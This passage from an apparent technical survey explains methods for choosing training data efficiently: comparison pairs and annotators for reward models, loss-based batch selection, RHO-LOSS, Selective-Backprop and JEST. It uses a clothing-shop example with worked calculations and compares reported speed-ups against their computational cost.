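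Near-ties are most useful when the two answers differ greatly but in ways that offset each other, such as a short exact answer against a long friendly one. People's choices then show how much they value each quality. Comparisons with a very large score gap $s$ reveal little, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-s}$. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* describes a related theoretical problem with earlier online algorithms, which need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The problem is worst for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are lopsided. The paper introduces an algorithm for which the number of comparisons grows only as a power of the range.

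The closest calls also take the most labels to settle and matter least, but Zhao and Jun's aim counts a mistake on one as heavily as any other. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. Their rule was not among the nine that Melikidze and colleagues tested, so those experiments don't show how it compares for training a reward model. For DPO, the evidence clearly favours large gaps.

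### Choosing who answers

As in proactive learning, the shop can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$ and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the better answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's. A tailor with $\beta = 2$ picks it 88% of the time, and a new assistant with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. One choice gives $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ of information about the reward difference, which is 0.42 for the tailor and 0.06 for the assistant, so the tailor's choice gives about seven times as much. When the two rewards are equal, it gives 16 times as much. If the tailor's time costs ten times as much, the shop should send close pairs to the tailor and easier ones to the assistant.

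At a difference of 3 the order reverses. The tailor is then almost certain to pick the better answer, so the tailor's choice gives hardly any information about the size of the gap, and the assistant's choice gives nearly four times as much. A program that scores every combination of pair and annotator makes these trade-offs automatically. Most such methods assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject, although the tailor may know fabrics well and delivery times badly. Liu and colleagues describe a method that drops this assumption and uses optimal experimental design to choose the conversation and the annotator together.

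The reliability model also assumes that everyone has the same preferences and differs only in how consistently they express them. But some customers may want a short answer and others a friendly one. A model fitted mostly to people who like friendly answers will rate an annotator who consistently prefers short ones as unreliable. If the program then asks that annotator less often, their preferences will have less influence on the reward model. One remedy is to predict rewards separately for individuals or groups, which takes more comparisons. Liu and colleagues treat whether to learn average, group or individual preferences as a decision to make before estimating anything, because the most informative person to ask depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to learn.

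## Reducible loss: skipping what is learnt, noisy or irrelevant

When the shop trains on a million scraped photos, it is limited by training steps rather than labels, and the selection score can use the model's loss on each photo.

Most methods for this setting use online batch selection. The program draws a large batch at random, for example 320 photos, and runs each one through the model to score it. It takes a gradient step on the 32 with the best scores and discards the rest. The next 320 come from photos not yet drawn in that epoch, so a discarded photo can't be drawn again until the next epoch.

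### Why the hardest examples mislead

The obvious score is the loss itself. In *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2015) ranked all the training examples by their most recent loss and drew the highest-ranked ones most often. Training on MNIST became about five times as fast, or three times as fast after they tuned the settings of both methods. When they favoured high losses very strongly, training sometimes diverged after a quick start, partly because many of the stored losses were out of date. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, their method beat random draws with replacement but not ordinary shuffling.

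*Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019) used a softer rule called Selective-Backprop, in which an example's chance of being used for a gradient step rises with the percentile of its loss. Networks trained this way got within 10% of ordinary training's final error 1.4 times as fast as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and 3.4 times as fast on photographs of house numbers.

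Selection by gradient norm, the length of an example's gradient $g_i$, has a firmer basis. The weights that Katharopoulos and Fleuret use keep the average step the same whatever the probabilities $p_i$ of drawing each example. The noise around that average does depend on them, through the sum

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}{p_i},$$

which is smallest when $p_i$ is proportional to $\lVert g_i\rVert$. Suppose nine photos out of ten have gradients of length 0.1 and the tenth has one of length 1.1. Uniform sampling makes the sum 0.13. Drawing the tenth photo 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time makes it 0.04. Computing every gradient in full would take too long, so Katharopoulos and Fleuret use the length of the last layer's "prediction minus label" vector, which is available as soon as the model has made its prediction.

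This argument is about estimating the average gradient over the training set. That average includes the wrong labels, so a less noisy estimate also helps the model fit them. The damage is much worse if the program drops the weights and trains only on the top-ranked examples. Suppose a tenth of the shop's labels are wrong. A random batch of 320 photos then contains about 32 mislabelled ones, and the program trains on only 32 photos from each batch. Once the model has learnt the ordinary photos, the mislabelled ones have the highest losses and can fill all 32 places.

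Mindermann and colleagues tested this by changing 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Uniform sampling reached 85% accuracy. Training on the tenth of each batch with the highest losses reached 28%, and training on the examples with the largest gradient norms reached 23%. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's weighted version reached 84%, because it gives less weight to each draw of a photo that it samples often.

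Softer selection does less harm. Selective-Backprop trained on about a third of the examples, so if a tenth of the labels are wrong, mislabelled examples can make up at most 30% of those it selects. Jiang and colleagues found that its final accuracy held up with 10% of labels wrong, but its error rose with 20% wrong. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports that with a quarter of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, Selective-Backprop had an error of 12.3%, against 8.5% for ordinary training. With half replaced, its error was 33.7%, against 13.3%.

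Hu and colleagues also tried ranking examples by the entropy of the prediction, which doesn't depend on the label. With half the labels random, entropy ranking reached the target error with half as many gradient computations as ordinary training. When they replaced half of the images with random pixels, entropy did slightly worse than the loss, because the model is also unsure about meaningless images. Neither kind of corruption had much effect on Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method, tested without its weights, but the method gave almost no speed-up. It uses its scores only when it estimates that they will help, and Hu and colleagues believe that it mostly trained without them.

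Highest-loss selection has the same weakness with language models. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, gave 20% of their training questions an answer that belonged to a different question. They report that 43.6% of the examples chosen by highest loss were corrupted. The exact figure is doubtful because they keep half of each batch, so even choosing every corrupted example would give only 40%. The bias towards corrupted examples still agrees with the image tests.

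A photo can also have a high loss because it is unusual. Mindermann and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supplied 80% of the images. Selection by loss or gradient norm took more images from the other 80 classes than uniform sampling did. Those classes were rare in the test set too, so learning them did little for average accuracy, though it may matter a great deal to people whose photos belong to them.

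### From held-out loss to a subtraction

Mindermann and colleagues look for the photo in the batch that would reduce the held-out loss most if the model trained on it. Finding it directly would require training 320 copies of the model at every step and testing each copy on the held-out set. They use Bayes' rule to avoid this.

Let $D$ be the data the model has trained on so far, $x$ a candidate photo and $y$ its label, and let $X$ be the held-out photos and $Y$ their labels. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the best candidate maximises $\ln p(Y \mid X, x, y, D)$.

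The joint probability of the candidate's label and the held-out labels can be factored in either order:

$$p(y \mid x, X, D)\; p(Y \mid X, x, y, D) = p(Y \mid X, x, D)\; p(y \mid x, X, Y, D).$$

In ordinary supervised training, a photo without its label doesn't change the model. The held-out photos alone therefore have no effect on the prediction for $x$, and $x$ alone has none on the predictions for the held-out photos. This simplifies two of the factors, and dividing gives

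$$p(Y \mid X, x, y, D) = p(Y \mid X, D)\,\frac{p(y \mid x, X, Y, D)}{p(y \mid x, D)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

$$\ln p(Y \mid X, x, y, D) = \ln p(Y \mid X, D) + \ln p(y \mid x, X, Y, D) - \ln p(y \mid x, D).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking. The other two are losses with their signs reversed. Writing $H$ for the held-out photos and labels together, and $L[y \mid x; D]$ for the loss on the candidate of a model trained on $D$, the score is

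$$L[y \mid x; D] - L[y \mid x; D, H].$$

This is the current model's loss on the candidate minus the loss of a model that has also trained on the held-out set.

The two routes agree in a small example. Suppose two models of ponchos are equally probable. One gives any poncho a 90% chance of being labelled "coat" and a 10% chance of "dress", and the other gives the reverse. The held-out set is a single poncho labelled "coat". The average prediction for "coat" is 50%, so the held-out loss is 0.69. Training on a candidate that is also a poncho labelled "coat" raises the probability of the first model to 0.9. The predicted probability of "coat" then rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the held-out loss falls by 0.49 to 0.20.

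The score gives the same answer without training on the candidate. The candidate's loss is 0.69 now and would be 0.20 for a model trained on the held-out poncho, so the score is 0.49. If someone had mislabelled the candidate "dress", training on it would raise the held-out loss by 1.02, and the score would be −1.02.

### Three approximations

The exact score needs Bayesian inference over millions of parameters, and a second model that trains again after every step. Mindermann and colleagues made it practical with three approximations:

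1. They replace Bayesian inference with ordinary training of a single network.
2. They train the second model on the held-out set only and never update it. This is the reference model.
3. They make the reference model smaller than the model in training.

The score then becomes $L[y \mid x; D] - L[y \mid x; H]$, the reducible loss. The method is called RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss selection.

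Mindermann and colleagues introduced the approximations one at a time to see how much they changed the ranking, using handwritten digits with 10% of the labels changed at random. Their closest feasible version of the exact score used an ensemble of five networks, trained to convergence after every batch. The table gives the rank correlation between the ensemble's score and each cruder version, where 1 would mean the same order. Each row keeps the simplifications from the rows above it.

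| Simplification | Rank correlation with the near-exact score |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five | 0.75 |
| One gradient step per batch instead of training to convergence | 0.76 |
| Reference model never updated | 0.63 |
| Reference model with a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

Some of the drop arises because each version selects different data, so the models themselves drift apart. Even so, 0.51 is a loose match.

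A closer match would not necessarily train a better model. On CIFAR-10, updating the reference model on the selected data got the main model to 75% accuracy in 24 epochs, compared with 30 when the reference model was frozen. But accuracy then stalled at 88%, while the frozen version reached 90%. The photos are selected to fill gaps in what the main model has learnt, so training on them gradually makes the reference model worse. Freezing the reference model also keeps the program from repeatedly choosing the same bad photo. Each gradient step on a mislabelled photo lowers the main model's loss on it while the reference loss stays fixed, so the score falls. The derivation therefore explains where the score comes from better than it explains why the practical version works, and the case for that version rests on the experiments.

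In full, the method runs as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on the held-out set.
2. Compute its loss on every training photo once, and store the results.
3. Draw 320 photos at random and compute the main model's loss on each.
4. Subtract the stored reference losses.
5. Take a gradient step on the 32 photos with the largest differences, then return to step 3.

### One batch of four photos

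Suppose a batch contains four photos, all filed under "coat". The first shows a plain coat that the model has already learnt. The second shows a shirt filed there by mistake. The third shows a sequinned stage cape, unlike anything else in the shop, and the fourth shows a long quilted coat that the model currently mistakes for a dress. The losses are invented for illustration.

| Photo | Loss | Gradient length | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
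|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Misfiled shirt | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Stage cape | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Quilted coat | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Selection by loss picks the misfiled shirt. Selection by the last layer's gradient picks the cape, because its unusual feature vector is 1.5 times as long as the others'. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's bound leaves the features out, so it would rank the shirt first. Selecting the photo with the lowest reference loss avoids both the shirt and the cape, but it picks the plain coat, which the model has already learnt. When Mindermann and colleagues tried this last rule on Clothing-1M, the model's final accuracy was 48%.

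Selecting by reducible loss chooses the quilted coat. The reference model predicts its label fairly well because the held-out set contains other quilted coats, so the main model's higher loss can still come down. The shirt scores low because its loss is high under both models, as nothing in the held-out set suggests that such a garment is a coat. The cape also scores low because the reference model was not trained on any stage capes. Once the main model's loss on the quilted coat falls to 0.4, matching the reference model's, the coat's reducible loss is zero and other photos are selected instead.

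The plain coat's reducible loss is negative because the small reference model is less accurate than the main one. This weakness can also make the program skip useful examples. If only a large network can tell a shirt-dress from a shirt by the cut of its hem, the reference model will have a high loss on shirt-dresses, and the program will tend to skip them just when the main model could learn them.

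### The original experiments

Mindermann and colleagues compared RHO-LOSS with six other ways of choosing examples, using seven data sets of images and text. They used default training settings and trained on a tenth of each large batch. The table shows some of their results as the number of epochs needed to reach a target accuracy, with the final accuracy in brackets.

| Data and target | Uniform | Highest loss | Weighted gradient norm | RHO-LOSS |
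|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M, 69% | 30 (70%) | never (65%) | 9 (70%) | 2 (72%) |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 79 (87%) | 81 (90%) | 57 (89%) | 39 (91%) |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, 75% | 62 (85%) | never (28%) | 57 (84%) | 27 (91%) |
| CIFAR-100, 52.5% | 133 (54%) | never (42%) | 132 (55%) | 77 (61%) |
| CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, 47.5% | 116 (50%) | never (4%) | 142 (48%) | 65 (60%) |

On Clothing-1M, the reference model trained on a tenth of the data and was right only 62% of the time. Across five network designs, RHO-LOSS matched uniform sampling with 18 times fewer steps on average.

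The size of the speed-up depends on the target accuracy. Uniform sampling reached 60% in two epochs and RHO-LOSS in one, a saving of half the steps. Uniform sampling then needed another 28 epochs to reach 69%, which was close to its highest accuracy, and RHO-LOSS saved over nine tenths of the steps to that target. The saving is larger there because a small gain in accuracy near a plateau takes many more steps.

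Wrong labels widened RHO-LOSS's lead over uniform sampling on CIFAR. They lowered uniform sampling's final accuracy by two points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, while RHO-LOSS lost one point at most. This is strong evidence that the score avoids random label noise. Wrong labels on the web are less random, since a website that files one poncho under "dress" probably does the same with its other ponchos. If the held-out set contains the same mistakes, the reference model will learn them, and the wrong labels will look learnable. Mindermann and colleagues did test a systematic error on handwritten digits, swapping the labels of classes that models often confuse. RHO-LOSS held up, while the other methods degraded.

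The CIFAR comparison gave RHO-LOSS an advantage. Every method trained on half of the images, but only RHO-LOSS used the other half, to train its reference model. In practice, someone using uniform sampling would train on all the images. Mindermann and colleagues also compared RHO-LOSS with uniform sampling on the full training set. They split the set in two, trained a reference model on each half and used it to score the other half, so they didn't have to set any data aside.

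| Data and target, full training set | Uniform | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 177 (90.8%) | 47 (92.2%) |
| CIFAR-100, 65% | 142 (67.8%) | 87 (68.1%) |
| CINIC-10, 80% | 146 (80.1%) | 70 (82.1%) |

CINIC-10 is a larger collection of small photos. The method still needed 1.6 to 3.8 times fewer epochs, but its gain in final accuracy shrank from four percentage points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and from seven to 0.3 on CIFAR-100. On clean data, the method therefore mainly reduces the number of training steps.

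On SST-2, a text data set of film reviews, RHO-LOSS reached 90% in three epochs and uniform sampling in six. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, RHO-LOSS reached 75% in three epochs and uniform sampling in 34, though uniform sampling's results varied widely from run to run.

Mindermann and colleagues also tried uncertainty scores from active learning, including BALD and entropy, in the same procedure. These sped up training on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10. The scores ignore the label, so they don't distinguish a photo that the model gets right with low confidence from one that it gets wrong.

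### One reference model for many runs

Training the reference model takes extra compute, but one model can serve many runs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, Mindermann and colleagues replaced the standard reference model with one that had 21 times fewer parameters. It was 7 to 11.5 percentage points less accurate than the main model, yet it sped up training at least as much as the larger reference model did. The same small model sped up training for seven network designs, though VGG11, the worst of them under uniform sampling, got no speed-up on CIFAR-10. It also helped with nearly all of 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. On Clothing-1M, a single reference model served all 40 training runs.

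A weak reference model is good enough for computing the score. A network that is wrong about a third of the time can still recognise that a shirt is unlikely to be a coat. Teams that train many versions of a model on the same data, as is common when searching for good settings, save the most because they can reuse the reference model. A team that trains only once has to count all of the reference model's training against that one run.

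Later work has looked for reference models that need no held-out data. Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, argue that the approximations in RHO-LOSS undermine its theoretical basis and that held-out data are often unavailable. They use CLIP, a model pre-trained on a very large set of captioned images, as the reference. They also keep an approximate posterior over the main model's last layer instead of using a single setting of its parameters. On CIFAR-100 their method reached 52.5% accuracy in 53 epochs, while RHO-LOSS took 77, although CLIP alone was only 41.6% accurate. On CIFAR-10 the two methods performed about equally. Part of the gain may come from the knowledge stored in CLIP, which the uniform baseline did not have.

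In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) score training examples for language models without a separate reference model. The score is the difference between the model's normal loss on an example and its loss with three similar held-out examples in the prompt. They use the scores to weight the examples in a batch, because keeping only the highest-scoring ones did worse. GPT-4o judged which of two trained models gave answers closer to the desired ones. Models trained with these weights won between 61% and 94% of comparisons with ordinarily trained models. Against models trained with RHO-LOSS scores they won between 46% and 57%, so the two methods performed about equally well.

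In those experiments, the held-out set deliberately differed from the training data, containing either cleaned-up answers or questions from one subject such as sport. Subtracting the reference loss then favours examples that resemble the held-out set, as well as ones the model can still learn. A clothing shop could use this to steer training towards the garments it sells most.

In reinforcement learning, many game-playing agents already keep an older copy of their own network, which can serve as the reference model. Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022) subtract this copy's loss from the current network's loss to decide which stored experiences to learn from again, in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*.

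Chen and colleagues use the rest of the batch as the held-out data. A gradient step on example $j$ changes the loss on example $i$ by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Averaging $g_i \cdot g_j$ over the other 127 examples in a batch of 128 estimates how much training on $j$ would help with new data. A shirt mislabelled as a coat pushes the model to call shirts coats, while correctly labelled shirts push it the other way, so the mislabelled shirt's average is low even though its gradient is large. The average must exclude $g_j \cdot g_j$, the squared length of $j$'s own gradient, because including it would favour the noisiest examples.

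Their method beat training on the full batch by about 2.3 percentage points, averaged over four fine-tuning tasks, but RHO-LOSS did not beat it. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, selecting half of each batch by reducible loss gave an average of 53.7%, compared with 52.6% for a random half and 54.2% for the full batch. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 68.0%, 66.8% and 68.5%. On these fairly clean data sets, RHO-LOSS did better than random selection, but not by enough to make up for discarding half the batch.

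### Open questions about the speed-up

RHO-LOSS scores each photo on its own, so near-copies can enter the same training batch. *Diversified Batch Selection for Training Acceleration* (Hong, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of the whole family of methods. The problem is smaller than it was for BALD, which ranked the entire pool, because RHO-LOSS chooses from a random batch. If the shop's million photos include 100 copies of one kimono, a random batch of 320 will contain one copy about 3% of the time and almost never two. The problem becomes serious when copies of a few images make up much of the data.

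The original experiments were also small by later standards. The largest used about a million photos, and the text experiments adapted a small pretrained model to short classification tasks. The method is meant for datasets so large that training ends before the model has seen every example once, but uniform sampling on Clothing-1M ran for 50 epochs, and the CIFAR runs lasted well over a hundred. A network that sees the same wrong labels fifty times can memorise them, which lowers its accuracy. It has much less chance to do so in a single pass, so skipping mislabelled photos could help less.

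Mindermann and colleagues measured speed in epochs rather than hours because running time depends on hardware, and because spare machines can score photos in parallel while one machine trains. A single machine must do both jobs, making predictions for 320 photos for every gradient step on 32. *No Train No Gain* (2023) therefore measured the results twice when it tested RHO-LOSS on pretraining language models, once counting the scoring against the training budget and once ignoring it.

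## Fewer training steps or less computation?

Choosing examples can reduce the number of gradient steps but still make training slower, because scoring the examples also takes machine time. In *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025), the method that reached the target accuracy in the fewest epochs took about 11% longer than random batches. Its extra arithmetic was less than 3% of the total, but launching it delayed every step by about 8 milliseconds. A simpler method needed 114 epochs instead of the 137 for random batches, and finished 15% sooner.

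A method can save training steps, arithmetic or elapsed time, and each measure has limitations. Steps differ in how long they take. Counts of arithmetic operations leave out the time a machine spends moving data and whether it can do the operations in parallel. Elapsed time depends on the machine and varies between runs even on the same one. *No Train No Gain* uses a standardised time, which is the average duration of a step on one reference machine multiplied by the number of steps. Researchers can then compare training times even when the runs used different machines.

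### What scoring adds to each step

In each layer, the forward pass multiplies the layer's input by its weights once. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size, one to send the error signal to the layer below and one to compute the gradient of the weights. If a forward pass takes $F$ operations, the forward and backward passes together take about $3F$.

Computing a loss takes only a forward pass. If the program scores $r$ candidates for every example it keeps, the cost of a step relative to uniform sampling is

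$$\frac{3F + rF}{3F} = 1 + \frac{r}{3}.$$

RHO-LOSS scores ten candidates for each example it keeps, which adds 10/3 training passes. Each step then takes 4.3 times as much arithmetic as a step with uniform sampling, so the method saves computation only if it cuts the number of steps by a factor of more than 4.3. Reusing the chosen examples' forward passes and running only their backward passes lowers the total slightly, to $(2 + r)/3$ training passes per kept example, where $r$ is the number of candidates scored for each one. Some scores need each candidate's gradient, not just its loss, which takes a full training pass per candidate.

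| Candidates per example kept | Loss scores | Loss scores, forward pass reused | Gradient scores, gradients reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 10 |

On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS took 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling and used about a quarter of the arithmetic. On the full training sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, it took 1.6 to 3.8 times fewer epochs than uniform sampling but used more arithmetic. Neither arithmetic comparison includes training the reference model.

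Selective-Backprop takes less time per step than choosing one example from every ten candidates, because it discards fewer examples. It computes the percentile $u$ of an example's loss among recent losses, scaled from 0 to 1, and keeps the example with probability $u^\beta$. The average of $u^\beta$ is $1/(\beta + 1)$, so $\beta = 1$ keeps half the examples and should make a step take 1.7 times as long as in ordinary training, which is also what *No Train No Gain* measured. With ten candidates for each example kept, it measured a factor of 5.3 instead of the expected 4.3, perhaps partly because the machine also had to load ten times as much text.

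Scoring more candidates brings diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best half of the candidates average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and the best tenth average 1.75. Going from two candidates per example to ten multiplies the benefit by 2.2 and the amount of scoring by five. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) prove in *OptiSelect* that, under this assumption, the gain per candidate is highest with two candidates per example. The gain per candidate equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, and the curve is highest in the middle, where the cut-off keeps half the candidates.

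### When spare machines hide the cost

Scoring is easy to divide among machines because each can score its own share of the candidates and return one number per example. When ten candidates are scored for every example kept, scoring takes 3.3 times as long as training, so four extra machines can keep up with one that trains. They score candidates for the next batch using slightly outdated parameters, and each step then takes about as long as it would with uniform sampling.

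But this uses five machines instead of one, with the other four scoring examples. If those four would have stood idle, or have too little memory to train the model, the scoring takes almost nothing away from training. If they could have shared the training, the fair comparison is with uniform sampling on five machines. Splitting each batch five ways would at best finish training five times sooner. On CIFAR-10, RHO-LOSS needed 3.8 times fewer epochs, so it would finish first only if splitting the batch gave less than a 3.8-fold speed-up. On Clothing-1M it would finish first easily. Anyone renting the machines by the hour pays for all five, whether they train or score examples.

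*No Train No Gain* notes that Mindermann and colleagues proposed scoring examples on extra machines but did not build or test such a system. It therefore reports its own tests both with and without counting the computation used for scoring.

### The learning-rate schedule error

Most training runs lower the learning rate gradually, almost to zero by the end. Large steps make fast progress at first but then keep overshooting a good solution, so the model gains much of its final accuracy only as the steps shrink. A model halfway through its schedule therefore performs much worse than it would if the schedule had been set to end there.

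A weak method can look fast when it is compared with a uniform run that is only partway through its learning-rate schedule. Suppose the shop plans 100 epochs for uniform sampling and 100 for a method that skips some gradient computations. The skipping method finishes in six hours with 88% accuracy. Uniform sampling also ends at 88%, but it takes ten hours and has reached only 84% after six. The shop concludes that skipping is 1.7 times as fast. But at six hours the uniform run still had a high learning rate, because its schedule was planned for 100 epochs. A uniform run planned for 60 epochs might have reached 87.5% in the same six hours, only half a percentage point below the skipping method.

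*No Train No Gain* found this error in several papers, including the original Selective-Backprop paper, so the speed-ups of 1.4 and 3.4 times that Jiang and colleagues reported may be too large. Researchers can avoid the error by giving every method the same budget, lowering the learning rate according to the share of that budget used, and comparing the models only at the end.

### BERT on a fixed budget

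Under these rules, *No Train No Gain* pretrained a version of BERT with 120 million parameters. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in text. Each method had 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and the researchers tuned each method's settings on the pretraining loss. For RHO-LOSS, they trained the reference model on a separate fifth of the data and did not count that training toward the time limit.

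Both methods worked better with milder selection. RHO-LOSS did best with two candidates for each example selected, the fewest tested, and got worse with three, four and ten. Selective-Backprop did best at $\beta = 1$, where it discards only half the examples.

The table gives the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out text, and the average score on the GLUE language tasks.

| | Uniform | Selective-Backprop | RHO-LOSS |
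|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 24 hours | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| GLUE, 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| GLUE, 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| Validation loss, 12 hours, free scoring | 2.21 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| GLUE, 12 hours, free scoring | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

The losses at 24 hours varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, so both methods were clearly worse than uniform sampling. The gap on GLUE shrank as the budget grew. Selection didn't help on any of the three text collections: web pages, books with Wikipedia, and a mixture including code and scientific articles.

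The last two rows are stronger evidence against selection. In these runs each method took as many steps as uniform sampling, however long the scoring took. RHO-LOSS scored ten candidates for each example it trained on. Its validation loss was 0.02 better than uniform sampling's, but its GLUE score was lower. Uniform sampling's loss improved by 0.11 when its training time doubled from 12 to 24 hours, so it would gain roughly 0.02 from an eighth more training. RHO-LOSS used 5.3 times as much computation as uniform sampling to get the same improvement.

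The experiments covered one small model, two selection methods and training budgets of at most a day, so longer runs could turn out differently. But selection helped very little even when the computation used for scoring was not counted, so that computation was not the only problem.

### JEST: choosing examples that belong together

The strongest positive result at scale comes from Google DeepMind. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, trained a network on billions of pictures with captions from the web. The network turns each picture and each caption into a vector. A contrastive loss pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes all the others apart. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for that combination is

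$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(\alpha s_{ij} - \beta)}\big) \text{ if they match, and } \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\alpha s_{ij} - \beta}\big) \text{ if they don't,}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers learnt in training. They have nothing to do with the $\beta$ of Selective-Backprop.

The network compares every picture with every caption in the batch, so how much it learns from an example depends on the other examples. It learns little from a photo captioned "red wool coat" in a batch of bicycles and soup, because a rough idea of a coat is enough to match the photo to its caption. If the batch also includes a photo captioned "burgundy parka", the network has to learn the difference.

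The method, joint example selection (JEST), computes the reducible loss for every combination of picture and caption, where Evans and colleagues use the word "learnability". Suppose three candidates give these values:

| Picture | "Red wool coat" | "Burgundy parka" | "Teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Parka | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Teapot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

If the program has room for two and scores each pair alone, it takes the coat and the teapot, with a total reducible loss of 1.1. The coat and the parka together have 1.7, because the network still confuses them and the reference model does not. JEST finds such groups step by step:

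1. Draw a large random batch, for example 163,840 pairs, of which 32,768 will be kept.
2. Run the pairs through the model in training, read the reference model's stored vectors, and compute the table of reducible losses.
3. Pick a first chunk of 2,048 pairs at random, favouring those whose own reducible loss is high.
4. Give every remaining pair a new score, adding its reducible losses against the captions already chosen. In the example, the parka's score rises from 0.3 to 0.7 once the coat is in, and passes the teapot's 0.5.
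5. Pick the next chunk using the new scores, and repeat until there are 16 chunks.
6. Take a gradient step on the batch.

Sixteen chunks were enough to match the reducible loss of batches from a brute-force search with thousands of iterations.

#### How much arithmetic JEST saves

Evans and colleagues first compared JEST with a uniform run on three billion examples. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the others come from the formula for computation, assuming the forward pass is reused.

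| Share of candidates discarded | Examples needed to match uniform | Fewer steps | Cost per step | Less arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 1.5 times | 1.3 | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 1 billion | 3 times | 2.3 | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 0.67 billion | 4.5 times | 4.0 | 1.1 times |

Scoring the examples used up nearly all the computation that JEST saved by training for fewer steps. But the figures probably understate JEST's benefit, because they compare the uniform model at the end of its schedule with JEST models in mid-run, which is the schedule error in reverse.

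JEST matched SigLIP, a model of the same design trained on 40 billion uniformly drawn examples, with up to 13 times fewer training steps. JEST++, a version with a better reference model, trained on four billion examples and used 23% of SigLIP's computation. It beat SigLIP by an average of 2.8 points at classifying photos and matching pictures to captions.

The 13-fold figure is partly due to comparing JEST++ with SigLIP, whose accuracy had levelled off, as uniform sampling's had on Clothing-1M. A model trained on four billion uniformly sampled examples classified 73.6% of ImageNet photos correctly, and SigLIP, with ten times as many examples, reached 76.7%. JEST++ reached 76.9%. A uniform run with the same amount of computation as JEST++ would see about 9.3 billion examples and would probably score between 73.6% and 76.7%. So JEST++ still does better at equal computation, by a few points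 at most on ImageNet and by more on matching captions.

#### Scoring at low resolution

Scoring candidates adds 133% to the computation of each training step when 80% of them are discarded. Flexi-JEST, which scores candidates using larger image patches, reduces this to 10%. Its image network cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. Doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels leaves a quarter as many patches and takes 72% less computation.

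A network that has only seen small patches scores badly with large ones, so Flexi-JEST also trains on half of each batch at low resolution. The arithmetic per step, relative to ordinary training, is then about

$$\underbrace{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.28}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{5}{3} \times 0.28}_{\text{scoring}} = 0.64 + 0.47 = 1.11.$$

Scoring still adds almost half a training pass, but training at low resolution saves enough arithmetic to make up for most of that. Uniform sampling can also train at low resolution, so a fair comparison should allow it to. When Evans and colleagues compared the two this way, with the same amount of arithmetic, uniform sampling improved, but Flexi-JEST still beat it as long as at least a quarter of the training data was at low resolution. Flexi-JEST++ outperformed SigLIP by 0.9 points on average with about a ninth of the arithmetic.

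#### The reference model

JEST's gain over uniform sampling depends heavily on the data used to train its reference model. Evans and colleagues trained reference models on web data filtered to different degrees. A billion loosely filtered examples gave a gain of 0.3 points, 300 million moderately filtered ones gave 1.5, and 100 million strictly filtered ones gave 2.7. The strictly filtered examples had clear pictures with well-written, matching captions.

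Of the three reference models, the one trained on strictly filtered data performed worst itself but was best at selecting training examples. For JEST++, Evans and colleagues enlarged the filtered collection by about 600 million examples, using model-written captions to replace those that fitted badly. The new reference model averaged 70.2% on eight tests, well below SigLIP's 76.4%, but JEST++ reached 78.2%. The reference model steers selection towards a particular kind of data, and the larger web collection supplies the breadth that the filtered one lacks.

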